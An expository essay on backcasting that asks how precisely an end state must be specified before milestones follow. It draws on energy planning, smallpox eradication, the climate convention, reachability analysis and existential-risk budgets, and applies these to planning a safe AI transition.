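# Specifying the end state when backcasting toward a safe AI transition

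## What backcasting is and what it asks of an end state

Backcasting is a way of planning that begins with a description of a desired future and works backwards to the steps that would lead there, whereas forecasting projects current trends forward. Planners use backcasting mainly for problems that take decades to solve and that present trends are making worse, such as a country's dependence on fossil fuels.

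One reason to work backward from a goal is that plans tend to follow forecasts. WikiEducator's *Backcasting explained*, a page from an online course, describes a government agency whose data point to 50% more road traffic in ten years. The agency builds roads for that traffic, and the new roads help bring it about. If the agency had aimed for 20% less traffic, it would have made different decisions from the same data.

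The described future is the end state of the backcast. A pathway is a sequence of events and decisions that leads from the present to the end state, and a milestone is a condition that has to hold somewhere along the way. In most versions of the method, the planner describes the end state, compares it with the present, builds pathways back from the end state to today, and derives milestones from the pathways. There is no standard version, though. In *Consolidating backcasting*, Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024) found 753 papers from 1973 to 2022, with practices so varied that they consider the label "backcasting study" not very informative on its own.

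### The steps in one Danish region

In *Back to the Future*, Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014) drew up an energy plan for the Region of Zealand, seventeen municipalities in eastern Denmark. Their end state was a region that in 2050 is self-sufficient in energy and uses only renewable sources.

They then compared this with the present. In 2008 the region's energy demand was 96 petajoules (a petajoule is a million billion joules). Oil, used mostly for transport, was the largest source, followed by coal. They projected that demand would reach 187 petajoules by 2050 without intervention, but that savings and efficiency measures could bring it down to 75. They counted 129 petajoules of local renewable resources, leaving out a few sources, such as geothermal heat, that they had no good way to quantify. They also excluded imported biomass, because growing it elsewhere could change land use there.

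The requirement that the region be self-sufficient in 2050 determines what it must do in the 2020s. The region cannot get 187 petajoules from its own 129, so demand has to fall, and Damsø and colleagues call the savings key to the whole plan. A straight line from 96 petajoules in 2008 to 75 in 2050 (the simplest assumption, and not one from the study) gives a milestone of 85.5 petajoules for 2029, the halfway year. If the end state did not require self-sufficiency, the region could buy the missing 58 petajoules from its neighbours, and saving energy would be one option among several.

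Damsø and colleagues described their end state twice. They set the goal, surveyed the present, and then worked out a full energy balance for 2050, with every source and use in it. The energy balance had to come after the survey because nobody can say in detail how a future system should match supply and demand without knowing the current one. So although the goal has to come first, the first of the four steps is rarely finished when the second begins.

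### Robinson and Dreborg on what the end state is for

The Canadian researcher John Robinson coined the term "energy backcasting" in 1982. *Futures under glass* (Robinson, 1990) proposed the method for changes over 20 to 100 years. His version has six steps: determine the objectives; specify goals, constraints and targets; describe the present system; specify the external variables; construct scenarios; and analyse their impacts.

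Quist (2007), *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, a doctoral thesis that compares four versions of the method, notes that Robinson took the criteria for a desirable future as given and did not specify who should set them or how. The analysis can then show whether a future that meets the criteria is physically possible, what social and political consequences it would have, and which policies it would require, but not whether anyone should want it. According to Quist, Robinson wanted to compare the feasibility and implications of several futures, not to produce blueprints. Analysts were supposed to rebuild any scenario they found to be physically inconsistent or harmful in some unforeseen way. The end state in Robinson's method is therefore fixed enough to test policies against, but open to revision if testing reveals such problems.

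Karl Dreborg, a Swedish researcher, proposed a different use for backcasting in 1996. He argued that forecasts rarely identify solutions that break dominant trends, because they are based on those trends, and that people's views of what is possible or reasonable can be a major obstacle to change. He thought images of the future should therefore widen the range of solutions people consider. As Quist summarises him, Dreborg thought backcasting most useful where a problem is complex and persistent, dominant trends are part of the problem, markets do not deal with its side effects, major change is necessary, and the time horizon is long enough for radical alternatives to develop. He expected a backcasting study to produce several images, each with a thorough analysis of its feasibility and consequences, and he wanted political parties, authorities, firms and the public to debate them.

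How precise the end state has to be depends on which of these uses the planner has in mind. An image meant to loosen people's assumptions can be quite impressionistic and still work. Robinson's purpose requires a stated target, because planners can't test a policy without one. Kishita and colleagues make a related distinction between goal-oriented backcasting, which mainly produces an image of a future that meets the goal, and path-oriented backcasting, which takes the image as given and looks for feasible routes to it. Even goal-oriented studies usually begin with a definite goal. In one Swedish example, the goal was a 63% cut in greenhouse gas emissions from Swedes' transport between 2018 and 2035, and the researchers then calculated what travel and freight might look like in a country that had achieved it.

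A precise end state does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. Wilson, Tansey and LeRoy complain in *Integrating Backcasting & Decision Analytic Approaches to Policy Formulation* that backcasting often has only a weak link to current policy-making. Kishita and colleagues describe two Dutch projects that support this criticism. One, on sustainable lifestyles, had no clear impact in the Netherlands. The other, on food, led to proposals but little implementation, although other researchers copied its approach.

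### Principles instead of a picture

The end state can be a short list of conditions that any acceptable future must satisfy, rather than a picture of one future. Holmberg and Robèrt (2000) take this approach in *Backcasting from non-overlapping sustainability principles*, leaving open which of the many acceptable futures will come about. They developed it with The Natural Step, a non-governmental organisation. Firms such as Ikea and the carpet maker Interface have used it.

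*Backcasting*, The Natural Step's short introduction for newcomers, uses two games to explain the choice between planning from a picture and planning from principles. Planning from a picture is like doing a jigsaw, where everybody fits the pieces to the image on the box. Planning from principles is like chess, where the players cannot foresee the final position but know what counts as checkmate. The practical argument for principles is that large groups almost never agree on a single picture, and that a very detailed one shuts out solutions nobody has thought of yet.

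The four principles, in Quist's paraphrase, are to use fewer resources, to emit less, to safeguard biodiversity and ecosystems, and to use resources fairly and efficiently. OERu's *Coloring Fun*, another course page, lists what such principles need to be: necessary and together sufficient for success, general enough for every sector, concrete enough to direct action, and distinct from one another. Holmberg and Robèrt argue that distinct principles help planners develop reliable indicators that do not overlap, so that nobody counts the same improvement twice. As a rule of thumb for choosing the next step, they suggest preferring investments that pay back fairly quickly and can also serve as a platform for later ones.

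Zealand can illustrate both kinds of end state, a set of principles and a picture, although Damsø and colleagues did not set out to compare them. Their principles, in effect, are that all energy is renewable, the region supplies itself, it harvests no more biomass than grows back each year, and food production stays at its current level. Their picture is the energy balance for 2050. Wind feeds the electricity supply directly, manure becomes biogas, household waste is incinerated, and 58% of the bioenergy becomes gas for transport, industry and combined heat and power plants. The region has 41.6 petajoules of surplus electricity, mostly from onshore wind, to send to neighbouring Copenhagen.

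Many other pictures would satisfy the same principles. Damsø and colleagues say that the surplus leaves room to recycle the waste instead of burning it, or to heat more homes individually. A planner who has only the principles can already reject some steps. For example, replacing coal with imported wood pellets would cut fossil fuel use quickly, but it would break the rule on self-sufficiency. The planner cannot yet tell, however, whether the conditions are compatible with one another. Only the energy balance showed that a region could meet all of them at once, at least on paper. Working out one picture in detail is therefore useful even to someone who doesn't want that particular future, because a list of attractive conditions may be impossible to meet.

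The chess comparison also makes the principles seem a little more precise than they are. Checkmate has an exact definition, so players can agree on whether it has been reached, but there is no such test for "Use resources fairly". "Emit less", at least in Quist's paraphrase, gives a direction but no stopping point, so a planner could follow it for decades without knowing whether the end state had arrived. The Natural Step presents its principles as something everyone can agree on, which is more plausible for the ecological principles than for the one about fairness. People can also agree on the wording of a principle while meaning different things by it.

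### The same method applied to AI

Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best human experts at almost every cognitive task. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its designers or users intend, though some writers use stronger definitions, for instance requiring it to also pursue the good of everyone it affects. Loss of control means that AI systems acting against human intentions have become the dominant actors and people cannot correct this. A single misbehaving program that its engineers can switch off does not qualify. An existential catastrophe is the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the obvious example, but the permanent subjugation of surviving humans would also count.

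These four terms are easy to confuse, but they refer to different sorts of thing. Superintelligence is a level of ability, alignment is a relation between a system and some people, loss of control is a state of the world, and existential catastrophe is an outcome. A superintelligence could be aligned with a user who wants something terrible. Humanity could avoid losing control to AI and still destroy itself with a pathogen. Avoiding one of these things and achieving another can therefore be quite different end states, even when the two terms usually appear together.

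Forecasters have the same trouble with their targets. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews predictions of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, defined roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the text, under the researchers' direction and review.) It concludes that much of the apparent disagreement arises because forecasters use different definitions and predict different things, such as technical capability, deployment or the transformation of society. Some disagreement remains even among people with similar training who look at the same data. A planner with a vague end state can leave even more unspecified than a forecaster with a vague target, because the planner doesn't have to commit to a date.

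AI strategy documents name an end state more often than they describe one. A theory of victory, which pairs an end state with a strategy for reaching it, can be built around "existential security", "a safe transition" or "aligned superintelligence" before anyone has settled what the term covers. Explicit backcasting does not by itself solve this, as a recent workshop shows. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshop, which was about how open AI models, data and software should be. Seventy-five people registered, more than half of them academics and most based in the United States. Groups of seven to nine imagined the world they wanted to live in ten years later, reasoned back to the forms of openness and governance that could make it possible, and then drew up actions and a research agenda.

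The resulting end state is a future of collective well-being and shared prosperity, in which AI is a shared and open resource that serves social and economic justice, personal agency, democratic participation and environmental sustainability. Few people would object to that, but participants proposed conflicting actions. Some proposed legal protection for developers who release open models, while others proposed holding developers liable for foreseeable harms. A single group wrote both "Openness is not voluntary; it is compulsory" and "Closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities". The shared vision doesn't settle either dispute. For example, people who want every model released and people who want exceptions could both agree to it.

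Smith and colleagues wrote the vision by merging what the separate groups had produced, so some of its generality may come from the merging. The tensions they found were mostly incompatible proposals in the notes and seldom came up in open argument. They did not want consensus and regard the plurality as a result in its own right. The workshop may well have succeeded at Dreborg's purpose, which is to get people to consider futures they had not considered. One meeting about openness is also weak evidence about AI strategy as a whole. Still, people followed the method and came away with an end state that gave them no basis for choosing between opposite policies. To get milestones from it, somebody would first have to specify which models must be open, how open, by what date, and who decides on exceptions.

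## How precise an end state must be before milestones follow from it

Questions like those the workshop on open AI left unanswered come up for any end state, and a planner can sort them into six parts. The condition is what must be true, for instance that a region uses only renewable energy. The threshold is how much of it is enough. The scope is where and for whom it must hold. The duration is how long it must hold, and from when. The evidence is what would show that it holds, and the judge is the person or body that assesses the evidence.

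The Zealand energy plan specifies the condition, the threshold, the scope and the year, 2050, but not how long self-sufficiency must last. A region that supplies itself in 2050 might be importing energy again by 2060, and the phrase "self-sufficient in 2050" leaves open whether that would count as failure.

### The clarity test

Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis (the formal study of choices under uncertainty), proposed the clarity test for checking how a target is worded. A target passes if a clairvoyant who knows every future fact but makes no judgement calls could say whether the world had met it without asking what the words mean.

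*Clarity Test*, a Stanford lecture slide, condenses the idea to "knowable in principle" and lists five sample variables. The price of gasoline in cents per gallon nearly passes, since the clairvoyant only has to ask which station, grade and day. Temperature above or below 100°F has a sharp boundary and needs only a place and time. Weather, as a choice among sunny, cloudy, rain and snow, is harder because many days have more than one of them. Whether a user needs help with Excel charts is harder still, because the clairvoyant may know that the user will spend twenty minutes looking for the right menu but not whether that amounts to needing help. The user's personality, "dominant" or "submissive", is the hardest, because even if she knows everything he will ever do, she still has to ask which behaviour counts as dominant. A minimum score on a particular questionnaire would solve this, but the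 variable would then be his score rather than his personality.

The clairvoyant test requires a target to specify its condition, threshold, scope and duration. It doesn't require the target to specify what evidence would count or who would judge it, because a clairvoyant needs neither. A target can therefore pass the test even if no real person could confirm that it had been met.

### Vague, ambiguous and contested

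A description of an end state can be unclear in different ways, which need different remedies. It is vague if it has no sharp boundary, like "low risk". It is ambiguous if it has several distinct meanings. For example, "human control of AI" could mean that people can switch the systems off, or that people decide what the systems are for. A description is contested if people dispute which meaning is right. A planner can deal with vagueness by picking a number, even a somewhat arbitrary one, and with ambiguity by using two terms instead of one. Neither remedy settles a dispute over meaning, because each side thinks the other misunderstands the concept itself.

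Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that some of these disputes never end, even though the parties have respectable arguments and evidence. His examples include art, democracy and the Christian tradition. People keep quarrelling over "democracy" even after they see that different parties use the word for different purposes, because each party maintains that its own use is the proper one.

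Gallie holds that a concept of this kind must credit somebody with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently without absurdity, and it must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Each party must also know that others dispute its use of the word, and have some grasp of the criteria those others use.

Gallie invented a sport to show how people can contest a concept. Teams play a game like skittles, without points or official judges, and whichever team plays best is the champion. One team cultivates speed, while others might care more about direction or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so they are all playing the same game, but each team's supporters call their team the true champion and try to persuade everyone else. Gallie notes that such a concept is liable to be ambiguous at first, because people can have different descriptions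 of the achievement in mind. It also stays vague, because one proper use of the word doesn't reliably predict the next. A planner who finds a target vague and ambiguous should therefore check whether people are also contesting it before choosing a definition.

Gallie holds that teams with different styles of play are contesting the same championship if their styles all derive from an exemplar, a past team or tradition that every side accepts as showing how to play. Without one, the teams may just be confused. Perhaps one is trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and using two words would end the dispute. The exemplar gives a rough way to tell a contested term from an ambiguous one. Nobody has yet seen superintelligence turn out well, so disputes about what that would look like have no exemplar. Some of them may be shallower than they seem, and separate names for separate outcomes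 could clear them up. People would still have to decide which outcome to pursue, but they would know that this was what they disagreed about.

### Smallpox and the climate convention

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the global eradication of smallpox as its policy in 1959. *The Certification of Eradication*, a chapter in a history of the campaign, describes how the WHO established that it had succeeded. The climate goal comes from the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), before governments attached a temperature limit. Article 2, in the UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention*, sets the objective of stabilising greenhouse gas concentrations at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system" (anthropogenic means caused by people).

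| Part | Smallpox eradication | Climate convention, Article 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | No illness caused by the smallpox virus | Stable greenhouse gas concentrations |
| Threshold | Zero cases, apart from contained importations | A level that prevents "dangerous" interference, with no number |
| Scope | A continent, and finally the world | The atmosphere |
| Duration | For good: no sign that the disease would return | Implied by "stabilization", with no length and no date |
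| Evidence | At least two years without a known case under active surveillance | None stated |
| Judge | Independent international commissions | None stated |

The smallpox criteria, as a WHO expert committee stated them in 1971, were precise enough to yield a date. The last person to catch endemic smallpox developed a rash in Somalia on 26 October 1977. Two years had to pass after the last case, so the campaign aimed to be ready on 26 October 1979, and WHO certified Africa free of smallpox that day. The World Health Assembly declared the world free of it in May 1980.

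A meeting in 1967 had chosen the two years without much discussion. The figure later proved cautious. In Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, health workers found new outbreaks 10 to 34 weeks after they thought transmission had stopped, well short of 104 weeks. Staff came to believe that one year was enough where surveillance remained active, but kept the two years to be safe. An arbitrary number was good enough because it erred in the safe direction and everyone could apply it.

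Some experts wanted the smallpox campaign to destroy every stock of the virus as well as stop the disease. That goal would pass the clarity test, since a clairvoyant could tell whether any stocks remained. But anyone else would have had to search every laboratory in every country, which the campaign judged impracticable and unenforceable. In July 1978 at least 14 laboratories still held the virus. Defining the end state as the absence of visible illness worked only because smallpox had no animal reservoir or latent infections, and people without symptoms rarely carried it. The same criterion would not have worked for tuberculosis, which can be latent.

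Even a definition based on zero cases needed an exception. In August and September 1978, smallpox broke out in Birmingham, England, where a university laboratory was working with the virus. The definition already excluded "well-defined and contained importations", and the Global Commission, which reviewed the evidence worldwide, treated the outbreak as one of those. Without that exclusion, someone could have argued that the two-year period had to start again.

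To show that a disease is absent, investigators have to show that they would have found it if it were present. In western Africa, teams looked for smallpox scars on the faces of children up to the age of 15. Some of these children had been alive when smallpox was still endemic, so a team that found no scars came under suspicion. The age of the youngest scarred child indicated when the disease had last occurred. WHO also offered US$1,000 for the first report of a confirmed case, which nobody collected. Its laboratories tested more than 4,000 specimens in each of 1978 and 1979 and found no smallpox.

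The smallpox campaign learned from a mistake that the choice of judge matters. At the Brazilian government's insistence, Brazil's own Secretary of Public Health chaired the first commission, which assessed South America rather superficially. Later years showed that its conclusion was correct, but WHO never again let a national of a country under review take the chair. For Indonesia, it appointed members from Australia and Malaysia, which would be among the first countries to suffer if smallpox remained there. Both arrived sceptical, which WHO's staff welcomed because a converted sceptic would be more convincing to everyone else.

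Hardly any of this existed when the campaign began. In 1962 WHO's Director-General suggested that a country could consider smallpox eradicated after three years without cases following "a satisfactory vaccination programme". That definition made vaccination a milestone, since the three years could not begin without it. The criteria of 1967 and 1971 instead required interrupted transmission, and required every country to have surveillance. WHO used the word "eradication" throughout, but a country that followed the 1962 definition would have prepared for different requirements.

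Article 2 of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) was widely supported despite its imprecision. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), 189 countries had ratified the treaty by December 2006. A clairvoyant could say whether concentrations had stabilised, but she would have to ask what "dangerous" means, because the convention does not define it. Article 1 does define "adverse effects", as changes with "significant deleterious effects" on ecosystems, economies or human health, but it leaves "significant" undefined.

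Article 2 adds that the level should be reached within a time-frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, does not threaten food production, and allows sustainable economic development. As worded, these conditions govern how quickly concentrations should stabilise, not what level is dangerous. They may also conflict, since a pace that lets a forest adapt could be costly for a poor country's economy.

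"Dangerous" is vague because harm increases gradually with warming, ambiguous because danger to a coral reef differs from danger to a harvest, and contested because people disagree about how much harm is acceptable, and to whom. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of the provision's history and interpretations, reports that specific examples of dangerous change suggest limits from 1 to 4°C.

Still, one milestone follows from the wording. Emissions must fall until they no longer exceed what oceans, plants and other sinks remove, because concentrations cannot stabilise otherwise. This is true at every level of concentration, so a planner can derive the milestone without knowing what "dangerous" means. She would need to know that to set a date, or to say how much greenhouse gas may accumulate before then.

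### Why a wider target has fewer milestones

The climate case is an instance of a general argument. Let T be the set of end states that a planner accepts, and let P(T) be the set of all pathways that lead into T. Call a condition a strict milestone for T if it holds somewhere on every pathway in P(T). Now suppose the planner accepts more end states, giving a larger set T′. Every pathway into T is also a pathway into T′, so every strict milestone for T′ is also a strict milestone for T. The reverse need not be true, because P(T′) may include pathways that are not in P(T). When the target grows, the set of strict milestones can only shrink or stay the same.

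A simplified example with three pathways for AI shows how quickly this can happen.

- The moratorium pathway begins with a treaty between the leading states. They then agree on a capability ceiling, a limit on how powerful AI systems may become, and the outcome is a lasting moratorium on anything above it.
- The shared pathway also begins with a treaty. The states set up a joint project, the project achieves verified alignment (outsiders have checked the evidence that its systems pursue what people intend), and the outcome is a superintelligence that the states share.
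- The national pathway begins with one state's lead over the others. That state achieves verified alignment, and the outcome is a superintelligence under its sole control.

The final outcomes themselves don't count as milestones here, since the question is what has to happen before them.

| Accepted outcomes | Conditions on every accepted pathway | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Shared superintelligence | Treaty, joint project, verified alignment | 3 |
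| Moratorium | Treaty, capability ceiling | 2 |
| One state's superintelligence | National lead, verified alignment | 2 |
| Moratorium or shared superintelligence | Treaty | 1 |
| Shared or one state's superintelligence | Verified alignment | 1 |
| Moratorium or one state's superintelligence | None | 0 |
| All three | None | 0 |

A planner's milestones depend on which outcomes she accepts as well as how many. If she accepts only shared superintelligence, she has three milestones. If she also accepts a moratorium, the treaty is the only milestone left, and she could do without verified alignment. If she instead accepts either kind of superintelligence but not a moratorium, she has to work on verifying alignment and could do without a treaty. If she accepts all three outcomes, she has no milestones.

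The argument is valid, but it depends on the planner's list of pathways. If someone thought of a way for companies to build a shared superintelligence without a treaty, the treaty would no longer be a strict milestone, even though the target had not changed. The argument also depends on which conditions the planner counts as milestones. "Either a treaty or a national lead" holds on all three pathways, so in a sense even the widest target has one milestone, but it is of little use to someone deciding whether to negotiate with other states or race them.

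A more serious objection is that few planners need strict milestones. If all three outcomes are acceptable, a treaty and verified alignment each still appear on two of the three pathways, so either could be well worth working towards without being necessary. This objection seems right, and it limits what the argument shows. But when no step is necessary, the planner has to compare options by how likely each pathway is and how good its outcome would be. Those questions are harder, and people who share a vaguely worded goal may answer them in opposite ways.

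### Passing on some readings or on all of them

A vague or ambiguous end state can be interpreted in several precise ways, and different outcomes satisfy each interpretation. Suppose a government says it wants "a secure future with AI". One official takes this to mean that no single state can dominate the others, which both the moratorium and shared superintelligence would satisfy. Another takes it to mean that people enjoy the benefits of an aligned superintelligence, whether states share it or one state controls it.

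If an outcome needs to pass on only one reading to count as a success, all three outcomes count and the phrase yields no milestones. If it must pass on both, only shared superintelligence counts and the phrase yields three milestones, including the joint project, which is not a milestone on either reading alone. The same five words could therefore give the government anything from no milestones to a demanding programme, without any change in the facts.

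If meeting any one reading of the goal counts as success, people can easily defend a strategy they already have, and opposed strategies can claim the same goal. Requiring success on every reading is safer, since nobody can later say that the goal meant something else, but it may be much harder and is sometimes impossible. If one official would accept only a moratorium and another only superintelligence, no pathway satisfies both, and somebody has to choose. A planner who does not want to choose yet can look for conditions that are milestones on each reading separately. In the climate convention, balancing emissions with removals is one such condition.

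### Reaching a state and being able to stay there

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft, has an exact method for working back from a target. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of one family of techniques, describes the reachable set as the states from which a system can reach the target at exactly the final moment, and the backward reachable tube as the states from which it can reach the target at any time within a given period. This difference corresponds to the duration part of an end state. It matters most for safety, because an aircraft that hits a mountain halfway through its flight has failed regardless of where it would have been at the end.

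Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis needs a set of end states with no unclear cases. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses a function that assigns a number to every possible state, and the failure states are those where the number is zero or less. The analysis works backward from the set of end states to find a set of earlier states, called the backward reachable tube. If the end states are a target to reach, the tube contains every state from which the best steering gets the system there despite the worst disturbances. If they are failures to avoid, the tube contains every state from which failure is inevitable whatever anyone does.

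Widening a target to reach widens the tube, so more positions are good enough and the milestones shrink. Widening the set of failures puts more positions off limits. A broad definition therefore gives more constraints to people who list catastrophes to avoid and fewer to people who list acceptable outcomes. It is also useful to consider the worst-case disturbance. In the AI example a pathway only has to exist, so the moratorium pathway counts even if a hostile state could wreck the treaty at any point. Control engineers would want to know whether the pathway survives the attempt. They can calculate the answer because they have equations for how their system moves, but nobody has such equations for governments and AI companies.

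*Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) adapts these ideas to the Earth system, meaning nature and human society together, and separates desirable states from safe ones. In its metaphor, humanity is in a boat on a river where the sunny parts are desirable states and the dark parts are undesirable. In a "shelter" the boat stays in the sun without any rowing. In a "backwater" it stays in the sun only as long as people keep rowing, and no route leads to a shelter. From a "lake" people can reach a shelter only by crossing the dark, so they have to choose between rowing indefinitely to stay in the sun and accepting a bad period to reach eventual safety. "Upstream" is everywhere from which people can row to a shelter.

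In the AI example, "moratorium" could refer to any of these. If no one wanted to build more powerful systems, it might be a shelter. If governments had to police it forever, it would be a backwater or a lake, depending on whether there was a way out. Planners who accept "a lasting moratorium" should therefore say whether it has to last without enforcement. If it does, removing the reasons to build such systems is also a milestone.

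### Targets that are too exact

A narrower end state gives more milestones but removes ways of succeeding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three steps on the shared pathway has an even chance of happening, independently of the others, and that the outcome then follows. A planner who accepts only shared superintelligence has a one in eight chance of success. If she also accepts a moratorium, which requires one of the same steps plus a capability ceiling with its own even chance, her chance rises to five in sixteen. That is more than double, but only one of her three milestones is still necessary.

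An exact target can also be the wrong one. Suppose the negotiators define the capability ceiling as a limit on the computation used to train a system. That definition would pass the clarity test, but developers with more efficient methods could stay under the limit and still build the systems the negotiators wanted to prevent. The 1962 definition of smallpox eradication had a related fault. It gave an exact number of years but counted them from the end of a vaccination programme, although what mattered was whether people were still infecting one another.

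A target can be so exact that nothing reaches it. Heitzig and colleagues give an example from a simple model of how carbon moves between air, land and sea. They call a state desirable if it has enough carbon on land and not too much in the air or the sea. With the limits they chose first, every state in the model is upstream, meaning that people can steer the system from there to a shelter, where it stays desirable without management. Raising the minimum for carbon on land above the level at which the unmanaged system settles would leave the same model with no shelter. At best, people could keep the system desirable by managing it forever, and at worst they could not keep it desirable. Heitzig and colleagues say that their parameter values are quite arbitrary, so the example shows only that a stricter definition can have this effect.

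If no pathway leads into the end state T, every condition is a strict milestone, because there is no pathway on which it fails. This includes contradictory conditions, so a treaty and the absence of a treaty would both be necessary. A backcast that seems to require everything at once may therefore be a sign that T is unreachable.

Planners sometimes discover this only after years of work. The Rockefeller Foundation's International Health Commission nominated yellow fever for global eradication in 1915. The goal was clear enough, but in the mid-1930s researchers realised that the virus also lived in animals, which made global eradication untenable. Health officials in the Americas adopted the smaller goal of eliminating the mosquito that spread the disease in cities, and later defined elimination as at least one year without the mosquito, confirmed by three surveys.

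The smallpox campaign had to relax part of its definition. The 1971 criteria allowed "eradication" only for whole continents, because the disease crossed borders easily. In practice this rule worked only in the Americas. Indonesia was certified in 1974, while smallpox was still present elsewhere in Asia, and western Africa in 1976, before Ethiopia and Somalia were free of the disease. For individual countries, officials began using "elimination" instead.

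## Existential security as a target

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord describes existential security as a state where existential risk is low and stays low. Existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which for Ord means extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia with little or no value. Ord wants humanity to reach existential security first and only then decide what to do with its future, in a period he calls the long reflection.

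Ord divides the work of reaching existential security into two strands. Preserving humanity's potential means getting through the dangers of the next few decades, mostly by reducing the most pressing risks. Protecting it means setting up lasting safeguards so that later dangers don't end in catastrophe either. Ord thinks people don't have to foresee those dangers now, as long as they take new risks seriously from the start and then manage or avoid them. A planner could succeed at one strand and fail at the other. For example, a treaty that ended an arms race might preserve humanity's potential for a generation without protecting it from the next dangerous technology.

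Ord proposes a budget for the total existential risk humanity takes over its entire future. The budget is small, and each century permanently uses up some of it. He does not aim for zero risk, which he considers impossible and possibly counterproductive to attempt.

### Working through the budget

If the risk of existential catastrophe were 1% in every century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, about 5% of the time it has already survived. Ord calls a 1% risk an excellent start but says people would have to keep reducing it.

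If the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on, the chance of surviving every century is 99% × 99.1% × 99.19% × …, or about 90.46%. This chance stays above zero because the risks have a finite sum, 1% + 0.9% + 0.81% + … = 10%. The chance of ever failing is about 9.5%, slightly below that sum.

The speed of the decline matters a great deal. If existential risk started at 1% per century and fell by only a hundredth of its value each century, the risks over all future centuries would sum to 100%, and humanity would have about a 37% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

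| Risk per century | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years | Never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1%, falling by a hundredth each century | 91% | 53% | 37% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 94% | 90% | 90% |

The three cases are hard to tell apart over the first thousand years. People living through them might see no difference, even though catastrophe is eventually certain in one and will probably never happen in another.

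Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, state the general rule. Let δ(t) be the hazard rate, the probability of catastrophe per unit of time at time t. The chance of surviving forever is e to the power of minus the total area under the curve of δ, so it is above zero only if that area is finite. The area is infinite for any constant positive hazard, and also for some falling ones. For example, a risk of 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on keeps falling, but its sum grows without limit. Still, humanity would have about an 87% chance of lasting a million centuries under that hazard, so eventual failure, though certain, need not be very worrying.

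"Low and stays low" is ambiguous because it could describe the risk in each century or the total. In a commentary on Ord's definition, Michael Aird restated it as a state where the total existential risk across all time is low, which preserves and protects humanity's long-term potential. Under this version, the risk can sometimes rise, and it doesn't have to keep falling if it is small enough. Aird's example is a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year. If the last stars died after a trillion years, the total risk until then would be about 1%. The restatement replaces two vague conditions with a single quantity, but it still gives no number for "low".

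### A version for AI

Convergence Analysis, an AI governance research group, defines "existential security" as a state where AI poses a negligible existential risk, either forever or for as long as people need to plan the future carefully. It adds that the state should keep humanity's options open, so a secure but mediocre future that nobody could change would not qualify. Unlike Ord, it gives a number for the expected time to failure, which should be several hundred or several thousand years.

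This number conflicts with Ord's figures. If the hazard is constant and the expected time to failure is 1,000 years, the risk per century is 1 − e^(−100/1000), or about 9.5%, roughly ten times the 1% that Ord calls only a start. With an expected time of 500 years, the risk is about 18% per century, slightly above Ord's one-in-six estimate for all existential risks over the coming century. A world could therefore meet the criterion even if AI alone made it as dangerous as Ord thinks the present world is. A constant risk of 1% per century corresponds to an expected time to failure of about 10,000 years.

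Convergence Analysis also argues that any existential risk that is not negligible makes catastrophe all but certain, given enough time. A hazard of 9.5% per century is not negligible in this sense, since it gives humanity only about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. The criterion is easier to defend if security only has to last while people plan. At that hazard, planning for 50 years would carry a risk of about 5%, and planning for 300 years about 26%. This defense would still require specifying how long the planning may take and which of those risks counts as negligible.

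Expected time to failure is also a poor measure of safety. A world with a 50% chance of catastrophe this year and a 50% chance of lasting exactly 4,000 years has an expected time to failure of about 2,000 years. That is well within the range, but nobody would call such a world secure. A limit on the chance of failure over a stated period would avoid this problem.

Convergence Analysis doesn't apply its number to the one real case it judges, nuclear weapons. It says the world has not reached existential security from them because deterrence works only as long as nuclear powers behave enough like rational agents. This judgement is based on how deterrence works, and it may well be right. But no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and somebody could cite those 80 years as evidence that the danger is small.

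### What 80 years without a catastrophe can show

Suppose the hazard has been constant at p per year. The chance of 80 years without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5% when p is a little under 3.7%. The rule of three gives nearly the same figure. After n years with no events, it puts the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate at about 3/n, and 3/80 is 3.75%. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe in the next century would be about 98%. Eighty years without a catastrophe is therefore compatible with anything from near-perfect safety to near-certain disaster within a century.

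Using the track record alone to show that the risk is below 1% per century would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe. Showing that even the looser target of a 1,000-year expected time to failure has been met would take 3,000 years, so planners who want to know sooner need other evidence.

The bound of 3.75% is also too reassuring, because only survivors can observe the record. If a hundred planets each faced a 3.75% yearly risk of extinction, about five would get through 80 years, and the people on those five would see a clean record, as people on Earth do. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence about extinction than about disasters that leave witnesses.

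For natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the record is much longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% per century. The estimate is based on past natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species survive. But Ord attributes nearly all present existential risk to human activity, and there is no long record of engineered pathogens or superintelligence.

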